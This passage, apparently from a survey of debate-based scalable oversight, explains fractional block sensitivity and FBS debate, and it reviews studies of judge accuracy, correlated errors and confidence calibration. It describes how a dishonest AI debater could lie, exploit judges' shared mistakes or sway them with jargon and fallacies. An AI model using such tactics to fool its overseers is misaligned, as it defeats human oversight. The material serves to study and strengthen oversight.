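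minimize Σ_i t_i, where t_i ≥ 0 for every subclaim i, and Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B

The best choice gives each of Alice's 66 studies a weight of 1/17 and each of the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its total weight is at least 1. The weights on all the studies sum to 66/17, or about 3.9.

A matching linear program shows that no smaller sum works. It puts weights on the blocks instead, with w_B for the weight of block B:

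maximize Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B, and Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i

We can arrange the 66 studies in a circle and give a weight of 1/17 to each of the 66 blocks of 17 consecutive studies. Each study belongs to 17 blocks, so the weights of its blocks sum to 1, which is its limit. The weights of all 66 blocks sum to 66/17. The two programs always have the same best value, so 66/17 is the answer to both.

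The block weights also explain why this number equals ρ. In prover-estimator debate, a dishonest Bob wants to overturn a true conclusion as often as possible while staying within, say, 1 percentage point of the truth on each study. He reaches the 3.9 percent limit by making his errors on all the studies in one block at a time, using each of the 66 circular blocks in 1/17 of a percent of cases. His problem is the second linear program with every number divided by 100, so he can multiply his errors by at most the fractional block sensitivity.

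The other two cases in the table are much more fragile:

| Alice's claim | False entries that overturn it | Weight on each study she relies on | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies support the drug, and 66 do | 17 | 1/17 | 66/17, about 3.9 |
| Most studies support the drug, and 50 do | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 1 | 99 |

A majority quickly gets sturdier as Alice adds studies beyond the 50 she needs. With 51, ρ is 25.5, and with 55 it is about 9.2. Beyond 66 she gains little, because even a unanimous count of 99 gives a ρ of 99/50, or about 2.

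### A debate by weighted sampling

Li and colleagues call their protocol FBS debate, after the initials of fractional block sensitivity. Before it starts, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims (such as a majority vote), on the number of splits d and on a limit for ρ. Alice then answers the question. Each round goes like this:

1. Alice splits her current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. She loses if her answers don't lead to her claim under the agreed rule.
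2. Bob works out the fractional block sensitivity at her answers. If it is above the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i. The next round is about that subclaim.

After d splits, the judge answers the last claim, and Alice wins if her answer was the same.

If Bob objects that an argument is too sensitive, he can use the block weights as proof. With a majority of 50, he lists the 50 studies and points out that each alone could overturn the result. He never has to list more than q blocks, because a linear program with q limits of this kind always has a best solution that uses at most q blocks. The judge can check that each block would reverse the conclusion and that the weights sum to more than the limit.

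In the drug debate, blind picking worked because every entry on Alice's list mattered equally. The weights extend this to any rule for combining subclaims. Suppose Alice's current claim is false. Correcting every subclaim she answered wrongly would flip her answer to the true one, so those subclaims form a sensitive block with a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which ones are false.

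If he picks one, Alice must defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. The debate stays on false claims through the last split with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and the judge then rules against her.

Obfuscation doesn't help Alice here, because Bob isn't looking for the flaw. In her search for factors of RSA-2048, the claim holds only if all ten intervals are free of factors, so ρ is 10. With a limit of 4, she loses in the first round. She could lower ρ to 2 by splitting the range into two intervals at a time, but she would need about 1,024 splits to reach single numbers, and the debate would end long before she got to a claim the judge could check.

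### Proofs and pooled evidence

Suppose a debate has three splits and every claim splits into 99 subclaims, giving 99³, or 970,299, final claims. If each claim depends on a two-thirds majority of its subclaims, ρ is just under 4, and Bob exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/4³, or one in 64. If each claim needs all 99 of its subclaims, his guaranteed chance is only one in 970,299, the same as if he picked a final claim at random.

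A developer can make up for a low chance of catching a lie by repeating the debate. If a lying Alice has a one in 64 chance of losing each debate, she has a 95 percent chance of losing at least once in 191 debates, which require the judge to rule on 191 claims. If her chance of losing is one in 970,299, the same confidence takes about 2.9 million debates, so it would be less work for the judge to check every final claim once. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to verify them.

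Mathematical proofs fare badly in this trade-off because they usually need every step. Splitting a proof differently doesn't help. If Alice lists all 1,024 steps of a proof at once, ρ is 1,024 and there is one split. If she splits the proof in half ten times, ρ is only 2, but 2¹⁰ is also 1,024. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so such proofs don't need a debate. The difficulty remains for long informal arguments in which each step needs human judgment and a single bad step invalidates the conclusion.

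Arguing that a proof is wrong is much easier for Alice. If she says a 99-step proof fails only at step 41, the proof can be right only if her answer about step 41 is false. All the weight then goes on that step, ρ is 1, and Bob is certain to pick it. So the sensitivity of an argument depends on the answer Alice defends as well as on the question.

### What it costs Bob to find the weights

Bob doesn't need to know whether any of Alice's answers are right, but he must solve the linear program. It has one constraint for each sensitive block, and q subclaims can have up to 2^q − 1 sensitive blocks. An ordinary computer can easily handle ten subclaims, which have at most 1,023. But the drug example has about 2.5 quadrillion, counting only the blocks of exactly 17 supporting studies.

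The drug example is easy because all 66 studies count equally, so Bob only has to find one weight. He has more work if the rule treats studies differently. If each study counts in proportion to its number of patients, for example, Bob has to check a set of weights by finding the lightest block that would overturn the result. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general but manageable for numbers of this size. With a sufficiently complicated rule, even finding out whether any sensitive block exists can be as hard as any problem in NP.

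Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple and efficient, but they don't bound the time Bob needs to solve the program. Bob can use weights slightly worse than the best, since the proof only requires every sensitive block to weigh at least 1 and the total to stay within the limit. But if he can't find such weights, he can't be sure that Alice's argument is too sensitive.

Even so, Bob's task looks much easier than in prover-estimator debate. He makes no calls to Alice's own abilities in FBS debate, whereas the construction behind the prover-estimator theorem used about 3 × 10²¹ such calls for ten subclaims at each of three splits.

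### What the new protocol improves

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over a set of questions and requires a Bob who has adapted to one particular Alice. In FBS debate, Bob uses the same sampling method whatever Alice does, and the guarantee holds for every question and against every Alice, including one with unlimited computing power. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her.

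This also gives developers a clearer training signal. In the earlier prover-estimator example with ρ = 4 and three splits, a developer needed about 65,000 debates to tell honest and dishonest rewards apart. In FBS debate, an honest Alice never loses if the judge is accurate, so a single loss shows that she lied. A dishonest Alice will probably lose at least once in 191 debates.

The new protocol doesn't relax the conditions on an honest Alice. She still has to find an argument with a low ρ at every split and answer every subclaim, so a debate with three splits of 99 requires 297 answers. If her argument is fragile, she also fares worse than in prover-estimator debate, which would reduce her reward. In FBS debate, she loses as soon as Bob demonstrates the argument's sensitivity.

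### Why about ρ^d questions are unavoidable

Li and colleagues prove that, for a given argument, no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgment as an oracle. This holds even if an honest Bob works with the judge, they see Alice's whole argument from the start, and they can question her as much as they like. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, they still need at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions to the oracle to be right at least 95 percent of the time. That is 58 questions when ρ^d is 64, and about 873,000 when it is 970,299.

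The proof places Alice's errors where the checkers are least likely to look. If the checkers may ask about only one study, the chance that their question falls inside a given block, averaged over the 66 circular blocks, is at most 17/66, so at least one block has a chance no higher than that. Suppose Alice's entries are false in exactly that block and true everywhere else. Unless the question falls inside it, the checkers see what they would see if she were honest. With m questions, their chance of noticing a difference is at most m × 17/66. Over several splits the sensitivities multiply, and the bound on that chance becomes m/ρ^d.

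This count includes Bob's questions to the oracle, which in practice are his predictions of what people would say, so it doesn't set a minimum for human time. Under doubly-efficient debate on the same argument, the judge would need to ask a person only one question, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 final claims.

The proof also requires all the final questions to be different. If 99 final claims depended on the same question, a single answer would settle them all. The bound applies to checking a particular argument, so a better argument for the same answer may be much easier to check. For example, Alice's search for factors is very sensitive to error, but the fast primality test settles the same question in far fewer steps.

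Li and colleagues consider two ways around the bound. One is to make more use of Bob, who in practice can solve the same problems as Alice and might be able to exploit the limits on her computing power. Their own protocol doesn't use this ability. The other is to stop treating human judgment as a black box. They think the classical methods for checking a single powerful machine are unlikely to carry over, because someone would have to "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open the possibility that a weaker assumption would work.

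Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial (a formula with only small powers), a judge can check a computation that uses the oracle by asking one question. Any database can be encoded in this form, so the method could suit claims about a large collection of documents, but no such formula is known for human judgment.

### Spot checks without Bob

In FBS debate, a program with a random number generator could replace an honest Bob. Chen and colleagues remove him entirely under a related condition, ε-robustness. A procedure is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers change. If Alice reports a wrong result for such a procedure, more than a share ε of her answers must be false, so the judge can catch her by checking about 1/ε answers chosen at random. In the drug example, at least 17 of her 99 answers would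 be false, and 16 random checks would find one with 95 percent probability.

The judge also has to stop Alice from changing her answers once she knows which ones it will check. In one protocol, she first sends a hash, a short string that commits her to her full list of questions and answers. She then uses standard cryptographic methods to prove that she knows a list that matches the hash and leads to her result. The judge picks random entries for Alice to reveal, and people answer the same questions for comparison.

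This protocol is secure only if Alice's computing power is limited, because otherwise she could find a second list with the same hash. Chen and colleagues give other versions that are secure even if Alice has unlimited computing power, but they need more rounds. In those versions, the number of human judgments also grows if some questions depend on earlier answers.

Robustness is a stricter condition than low sensitivity because it weights every answer equally. For the drug question, equal weights of 1/17 on all 99 studies sum to 5.8, while the best weights sum to 3.9. The difference grows with each split. In an argument with three splits, each depending on 66 of 99 subclaims, a liar could overturn the result by answering 17³ (4,913) of the 970,299 final claims falsely, or about half a percent. The judge would then need about 590 random checks for 95 percent confidence, compared with at most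 191 in FBS debate.

Alice's work differs even more. Without Bob, she must carry out the whole procedure and commit to all 970,299 answers, and everyone must agree on the procedure in advance. In FBS debate, she builds her argument as she goes and answers 297 subclaims. Li and colleagues therefore consider the frameworks incomparable, meaning each can handle situations that the other can't.

### How sturdy are real arguments?

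Both approaches depend on arguments that have more evidence than they need, and it is unclear how often such arguments exist. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether stable arguments can exist without plenty of independent evidence, and when debaters can find such evidence in practice.

Jacob Pfau proposed a test in the comments on their post. The debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only they can see the proof. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here. If debaters could still find stable arguments, that would be encouraging for questions of research judgment, such as which experiment to run next.

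In the same discussion, Beth Barnes argued that stability and size trade off against each other. She thought the important factor was how fast the judge gains evidence about who is lying as the debate moves through the argument. The quantity ρ^d roughly measures this. For example, five splits with a ρ of 4 and ten splits with a ρ of 2 both give 1,024.

Researchers already test some real arguments for fragility. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) compared stability to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, which leaves out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. This check is much weaker than a limit on ρ. A majority of 51 out of 99 studies would pass because no single study can overturn it, even though any two can and ρ is 25.5.

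### When the evidence shares a flaw

The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate included a way to make arguments stable by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that a judge couldn't verify this independence by asking the oracle more questions. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, analyzes what happens when the evidence isn't independent.

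Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of three pieces is wrong about one time in 3,400, and a majority of nine about one time in 80 million. Now suppose all the pieces depend on the same hidden assumption, which is false 1 percent of the time. Each piece is still wrong 1 percent of the time, so checking them individually doesn't reveal the shared assumption. But because they all fail together, the majority is also wrong 1 percent of the time, however many pieces Alice collects.

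Weaker correlations between errors also limit how much extra evidence can add. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, then n pieces of evidence are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which is never more than 1/r. With a correlation of 0.01, a hundred pieces are worth about 50 independent ones, and ten billion are worth about 100.

The post suggests a partial defense. A developer could estimate the correlation between errors from past debates, then bound the remaining risk with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far above its average. If each piece has an error rate of 1 percent and the correlation is 0.01, even a very large majority vote could be wrong up to about one time in 2,400. That may be good enough for many purposes, but if the errors were independent, the vote would be almost perfectly reliable. The post also warns that a patient Alice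 could build up a clean record before exploiting a shared flaw.

The July 2026 correction changed the part of the theory that this argument targeted. The corrected paper drops the majority-vote construction, and its definition of ρ covers every way errors can coincide. For 99 pieces of evidence that all support a claim, ρ is 99/50, so if each piece is wrong 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong at most 1.98 percent of the time. It reaches that maximum only if exactly 50 pieces are wrong whenever any are. The majority is then wrong more often than in the post's example, where all the pieces fail at once, because 50 errors are enough to make the majority wrong and further errors at the same time have no effect.

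The corrected guarantee therefore holds even when errors are correlated, but it is much weaker than the one the majority vote seemed to provide. A single piece of evidence is wrong only 1 percent of the time, and in the worst case, adding 98 more makes the conclusion less reliable. Extra evidence can still help if the errors are partly independent, but someone has to establish that independence from outside the protocol.

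AI models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models like these could never raise that number above about 2.6.

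The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that nine models with independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But the nine votes were also worth only about two independent votes in a separate test, where the models chose the better of two answers. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

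If pieces of evidence with an error rate of 1 percent were as strongly correlated as these models, Cantelli's inequality would allow a majority vote over many pieces to be wrong up to 1.6 percent of the time. This matters for Chen and colleagues' suggestion that developers could make a task robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Asking several similar models could improve reliability much less than collecting the same number of independent votes.

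A shared flaw can also invalidate the rule for combining subclaims. FBS debate assumes that this rule is valid, so that correct answers to the subclaims always lead to the correct conclusion. Suppose all 66 favorable studies used the same faulty batch of patient records. Every entry on Alice's list is still true, because each study does report that the drug works, but the rule that most studies settle the question has failed. Bob can't discover this by sampling, because every study he picks will match what Alice said about it. The judge would have to notice the problem when approving the rule. Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether a person who sees just three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

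## How accurate must the judge be?

Even a strong argument ends with a question that a judge has to answer. In the drug debate, the judge has to read study 41 and say whether it shows that the drug works. The theorems for the halving debate and FBS debate assume that this answer is always right. The noisy version of doubly-efficient debate allows individual judges to be wrong, as long as the average over many judges is right.

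This weaker assumption is reasonable when errors are random. Suppose study 41 is sound and each reader independently has a 30 percent chance of misreading it. A majority of 101 readers will then be wrong only about one time in 77,000.

Averaging doesn't help with systematic error, where many people make the same mistake. Suppose study 41 is a crossover trial, which gives each patient the drug for one period and a placebo for another. Suppose also that 70 percent of readers wrongly believe such trials prove nothing. A reader picked at random has a 30 percent chance of judging the study correctly, but a majority vote of 101 readers will almost certainly be wrong.

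AI judges have the same problem. *SLMJury* (2026) used small language models to judge whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes.

### Letting Bob overrule the readers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for a protocol that works even when people make the same mistakes and nobody knows where those mistakes are. He assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of some specified set of questions. Before the debate, Bob chooses which questions to overrule, up to a fraction ε of the set. If the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob's answer replaces the judge's.

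Suppose the set is the 99 drug studies and ε is 10 percent, so Bob can overrule nine readings. If most studies don't support the drug, at most 49 do. Readers' mistakes can raise the apparent count to no more than 58. Bob overrules the nine misread studies, which brings the count back to 49, and Alice loses.

A dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true claim. Alice needs at least 59 studies that readers recognize as supporting the drug, so that 50 remain after he overrules nine. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any share ε of the questions. This is close to the robustness condition that lets Chen and colleagues do without Bob.

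The value of ε depends on which questions it covers. Irving contrasts the questions people normally face with the ones that reach them at the end of a debate between trained debaters. People may be wrong on only 1 percent of ordinary questions about medical studies. But if that 1 percent consists of questions about crossover trials, and Alice builds her case on crossover trials, people will be wrong on nearly every question that reaches them. A developer can observe which questions trained debaters send to people, but would still have to assume that people are mostly right about them.

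A very broad set causes the opposite problem. A commenter on the post pointed out that the answers relevant to one question may be a tiny fraction of the set, so Bob could overrule all of them. If the set were the entire medical literature, the 99 drug studies would be far less than 10 percent of it, and Alice could never win, however good her evidence was.

Bob's list of questions to overrule could also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him about each question as it comes up. The developer would reset Cliff after every answer, as in cross-examination, and test him on random questions to check that he doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving didn't know how to let him do this in stages, since different branches of an argument can lead to the same question. No one has proved that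 the method works when the debaters have limited computing power.

Another commenter asked how to measure ε on questions with no known answers. Someone replied that teams of experts could spend much longer on some of the questions, which would give a partial estimate. Another option was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it a little. A developer would then know how much error is tolerable, but not how much error people make.

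### A judge with little time

A judge can also reach the wrong answer without making any mistake if it doesn't see enough. In the model Kovařík and Carey analyze, each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1 and then reveals a fixed number of true facts. The judge updates its belief correctly after each fact, but doesn't consider why the debaters chose those facts. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

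Debate can work well here if the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a drug works, and each debater has two turns. Three pieces of evidence support the drug, multiplying the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and three count against it, dividing the odds by 4, 2 and 2. Each debater shows its two strongest pieces, so the judge ends with odds of 32 to 8, or a probability of 80 percent. All six pieces together would give odds of 64 to 16, which is also 80 percent.

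The judge gets the right answer because the two unseen pieces cancel out. If there were nine more pieces against the drug, each halving the odds, the debate would go as before and the judge would still say 80 percent, even though the full evidence would put the probability below 1 percent. Debate in this model therefore favors a side with a few strong points over a side with many weak ones.

Debate fails completely on some questions that require the judge to combine facts. Suppose the question is whether the number of sound studies among three is odd, and each study is as likely to be sound as not. Each debater has two turns. One uses them to reveal whether two of the studies are sound, and the other reveals irrelevant facts. Without knowing about the third study, the judge stays at 50 percent, so the best answer for both debaters is "50 percent". That is always 50 percentage points off,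 since the correct answer is either 0 or 100 percent. With a third turn each, either debater could have settled the question.

Some questions are also unfair to one side. If a claim is true only when ten facts all hold, and each has an even chance, a debater with five turns can raise the judge's belief to only 1 in 32, even if the claim is true. The opponent only has to avoid mentioning the other five facts. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely objection that takes several turns to answer. Longer debates would fix these failures, but a more careful judge wouldn't, because the judge in the model already reasons correctly about each fact.

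Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for such failures by swapping the speaking order. In their model, whoever speaks second has an advantage. If swapping the order greatly changes the rewards, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

### How well do people judge debates?

A human judge's accuracy depends a lot on skill and care. In the story debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84 percent of the time overall, and the better half were each right at least 90 percent of the time. Of the wrong rulings, 25 percent came from judges who stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In 38 percent, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29 percent the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. (Some rulings had more than one cause.) Rules such as a required second round could prevent some of these mistakes.

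The judges in that experiment had almost no opinion beforehand, because they hadn't read the stories. In 91 percent of debates, they started out between 45 and 55 percent confident in each answer. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether debate can correct someone who already believes something false.

Carro and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They recruited 507 people online and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about each topic, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Before reading anything, participants chose which of two statements they thought was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

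The researchers also balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, will probably also answer questions about American policy towards them incorrectly. Without this control, a debate could seem to work just because most judges already knew the answer.

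The rise in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent is encouraging but modest. Judges who guessed again at random would have risen to about 50 percent, so the debates may have helped less than the 16-point gain suggests. The result is also far below the 84 percent in the story debates, where judges could question the debaters, see verified quotations and decide when to stop. Most judges in the newer experiment only read a short transcript. The researchers wrote the true and false statements, and no experts in the relevant fields checked them.

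Debate corrected more beliefs than it reversed, but it doesn't always weaken a false belief. The team also tested AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, instructing them to hold either a true or a false general belief. The accuracy of judges given a false belief fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent after the debate.

Combining several people's rulings improved accuracy. When small groups voted after reading a debate, with each vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. In panels of copies of one AI model, discussion sometimes spread mistakes, and outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

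### Judging an AI that is usually right

These experiments gave judges two sides that were equally likely to be right. In practice, people may know that a system is usually right and be tempted to agree with it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this with 106 freelancers who answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

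The lists didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the others. GPT-4's own answers were right 75 percent of the time, so participants could have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after doing their research. They often took a lack of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote that they "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B", which was the correct answer. The research questions contributed to this, since experts thought only 39 percent of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

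An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to debate. People helped by an older model were right 69 percent of the time, and others who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73 percent. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. Neither experiment tested a debate with several turns, which could work better.

The results show why a judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. If Alice is right on 75 percent of questions, a judge who always agrees with her is also 75 percent accurate but provides no soundness, because the judge accepts every wrong answer she gives.

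AI judges also tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, counted the two kinds of error separately. In 14 of 20 experimental settings, accepted wrong answers made up at least 70 percent of the errors. In one set of 982 debates, the judge accepted a wrong answer 13.5 percent of the time and rejected a right one 3.4 percent of the time. A developer should therefore measure the two error rates separately.

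### Can a debater cause the judge's mistakes?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can mislead people through style. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. A model then rewrote one side's arguments by making them longer, adding jargon, using logical fallacies, or placing information early to anchor the judge's view. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

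On average, the rewriting shifted rulings by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. The estimated effects of the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the samples were too small to establish an effect for any single style.

Majority voting could make such a shift much more damaging. Suppose judges would normally split evenly on a question, and only one side uses the misleading style. Each judge then favors that side 58.6 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 judges favors it about 96 percent of the time.

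The size of the shift may not be typical, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also told the models to use these styles, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would learn them. But training debaters to win would favor arguments in a similar way, by rewarding whatever moves the judge.

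Only 30 percent of participants could tell which side the researchers had rewritten. These participants chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else, so teaching judges to recognize such tactics might help. Judges who explained their decision in terms of physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for other judges. That doesn't prove that focusing on evidence made them more accurate, since better judges may pay more attention to evidence.

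Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. This is a warning sign by Kovařík and Carey's test, although in their model the second speaker has the advantage. However, the order was the same in every debate about a given story, and there were only four stories, so the two in which the correct side spoke first may just have been easier.

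All these experiments asked people to rule on a whole case, but the theorems for recursive debate require accuracy on the one small claim left at the end. A question like "Does this study report fewer deaths in the treated group?" leaves much less room for rhetoric than a murder mystery. But a dishonest debater may have steered the debate towards that question because people tend to get it wrong. None of these experiments measured how accurate judges are on small claims that a dishonest debater may have selected.

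### When the reward depends on probabilities

Some protocols also need a judge or debater to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70 percent of the claims it calls 70 percent likely are true. A judge can be calibrated without being accurate. If two answers are equally likely to be right, a judge who always says 50 percent is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Michael and colleagues scored their judges with a formula that depends on both:

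score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge extended the debate)

A judge who reports 50 percent confidence at the start and stops scores −1. In debates between people, the average score was −0.89, only slightly better, even though judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time. If they had reported 84 percent confidence in every ruling, they would have averaged about −0.75. Overconfidence lowered the average, because judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right only 88 percent of the time. In consultancy with human experts, the average was −1.24, so judges would have scored better by reporting 50 percent at the start and stopping.

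Confidence can still help a developer decide which rulings to use. Carro and colleagues found that judges were right 61.3 percent of the time after debates, but 75 percent of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or higher. A developer who kept only those rulings would discard about 72 percent of all rulings. This filter also depends on having an opponent, since consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate.

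In prover-estimator debate, Bob is the one who has to give good probabilities, and being calibrated on average isn't enough. Suppose he gives every subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true, and 90 percent of them are. Alice notices that the short subclaims, which make up four-fifths of the total, are always true, while the long ones are true only half the time. If she picks a long one and says 90 percent is too high, she gains 0.4 times the stake on average.

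The tests in the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in effect require Bob to be calibrated, to within a small margin, on every group of subclaims that Alice can recognize.

### Models that grow more confident as they argue

Language models have often done badly at a simpler version of this task. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models from early 2025 or earlier, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its own chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the two numbers should add to about 100 percent.

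| Type of debate | Average stated chance after the first speech | After the last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies that knew their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7 percent of the debates between different models, both sides ended up putting their chance of winning at 75 percent or higher. Differences in skill can't explain the overconfidence, because copies of the same model showed it too. A prompt that asked the models to consider why they might lose reduced the rise in confidence to about 3 points. People are overconfident too. In an earlier study, college debaters put their chance of winning at 65 percent on average.

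These numbers don't directly measure what prover-estimator debate requires. The models estimated who would win an argument about policy, while Bob has to estimate whether subclaims are true. He would also lose reward for bad estimates, whereas no reward depended on the models' estimates in this experiment. But if Bob's probabilities also rose whenever Alice objected to them, she could learn to exploit the pattern.

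*CRAwDAD* (2025) found something similar when two models debated questions about cause and effect. Neither model ever reported confidence below 60 percent. A model's confidence didn't fall when it defended its answer against criticism, and the other model usually became more confident when it changed its mind. Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, but the debates still corrected many mistakes, including 577 cases in which the first model began with more than 90 percent confidence in a wrong answer.

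In ordinary conversation, models can have the opposite problem and give up a correct answer when a user disagrees. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reviews this research and points out that most calibration work has tested only single questions. A model that is well calibrated on its first answer can lose that calibration once someone argues with it.

Training may help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that rewards models for being both correct and calibrated during a debate, and teaches them to account for each other's confidence. Those models are trying to reach a correct answer together, but Bob would have to stay calibrated against Alice, who gets a higher reward whenever she finds a flaw in his estimates.

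### Which errors can a debate absorb?

The effect of a judge's errors depends on whether they are random and on who benefits from them. Suppose Alice fails a test if she loses even one of its debates. If the judge is always right, 191 debates of FBS debate with ρ = 4 and three splits are enough to catch her lying with 95 percent probability.

| Errors on the last claim | Chance that an honest Alice fails | Chance that a lying Alice fails |
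|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | at least 95% |
| One reader, wrong at random 1% of the time | 85% | at least 99% |
| Majority of five such readers | 0.2% | at least 95% |
| All readers reject the same 1% of true claims | 85% | about 99% |
| All readers accept every false claim that Alice uses | 0% | 0% |

Random errors are easy to fix. With one reader, an error rate of just 1 percent ruins the test for an honest Alice, but asking five readers about each final claim almost restores the original guarantee.

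Prover-estimator debate also needs a very accurate final ruling. With the same ρ and number of splits, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice only 1/256 (about 0.004) of a point per debate. If she bets on a true last claim and the judge has a 1 percent chance of calling it false, she loses an average of 0.01 points to that error, more than twice her guaranteed reward. Here, too, adding readers can fix this if their errors are independent.

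When all readers reject the same true claims, adding more readers doesn't help. An honest Alice has to avoid those claims or lose, so the developer misses some correct answers. This makes debate less useful, but it doesn't reward lying.

The last row is the dangerous one because a lying Alice never fails. In the drug debate, she needs only 17 false entries that readers will accept. A judge could be right about 99.9 percent of all medical studies and still be wrong about those 17. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure produces this kind of pattern, because the mistakes that survive are the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Irving's rule would let Bob overrule the 17 readings only if they make up at most a share ε of the questions. If the questions are the 99 studies, ε would have to be at least 17.2 percent, and an honest Alice would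 then need 67 supporting studies, one more than she has.

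## What if one side is stronger than the other, or than the judge?

A judge who can read one study correctly may still fail to follow two debaters who know far more about medicine, and so may miss the better argument. One debater may also argue its case much better than the other, and if the honest debater is too weak, it may never make the better argument.

In the theorems, the judge can be far weaker than the debaters, as long as it can rule on the last small claim. In most experiments, though, the judge has to follow the whole transcript.

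*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the original proposal as a debate between "two equally capable AIs". Researchers usually try to make the debaters equal by using two copies of one model.

### Two copies can be unequal

Two copies of a model have the same knowledge and skills, but one may have an answer that is easier to defend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared models in debates about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't see. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the text. When two different models debated, they argued each question twice and swapped sides, so that neither gained from getting the easier answers.

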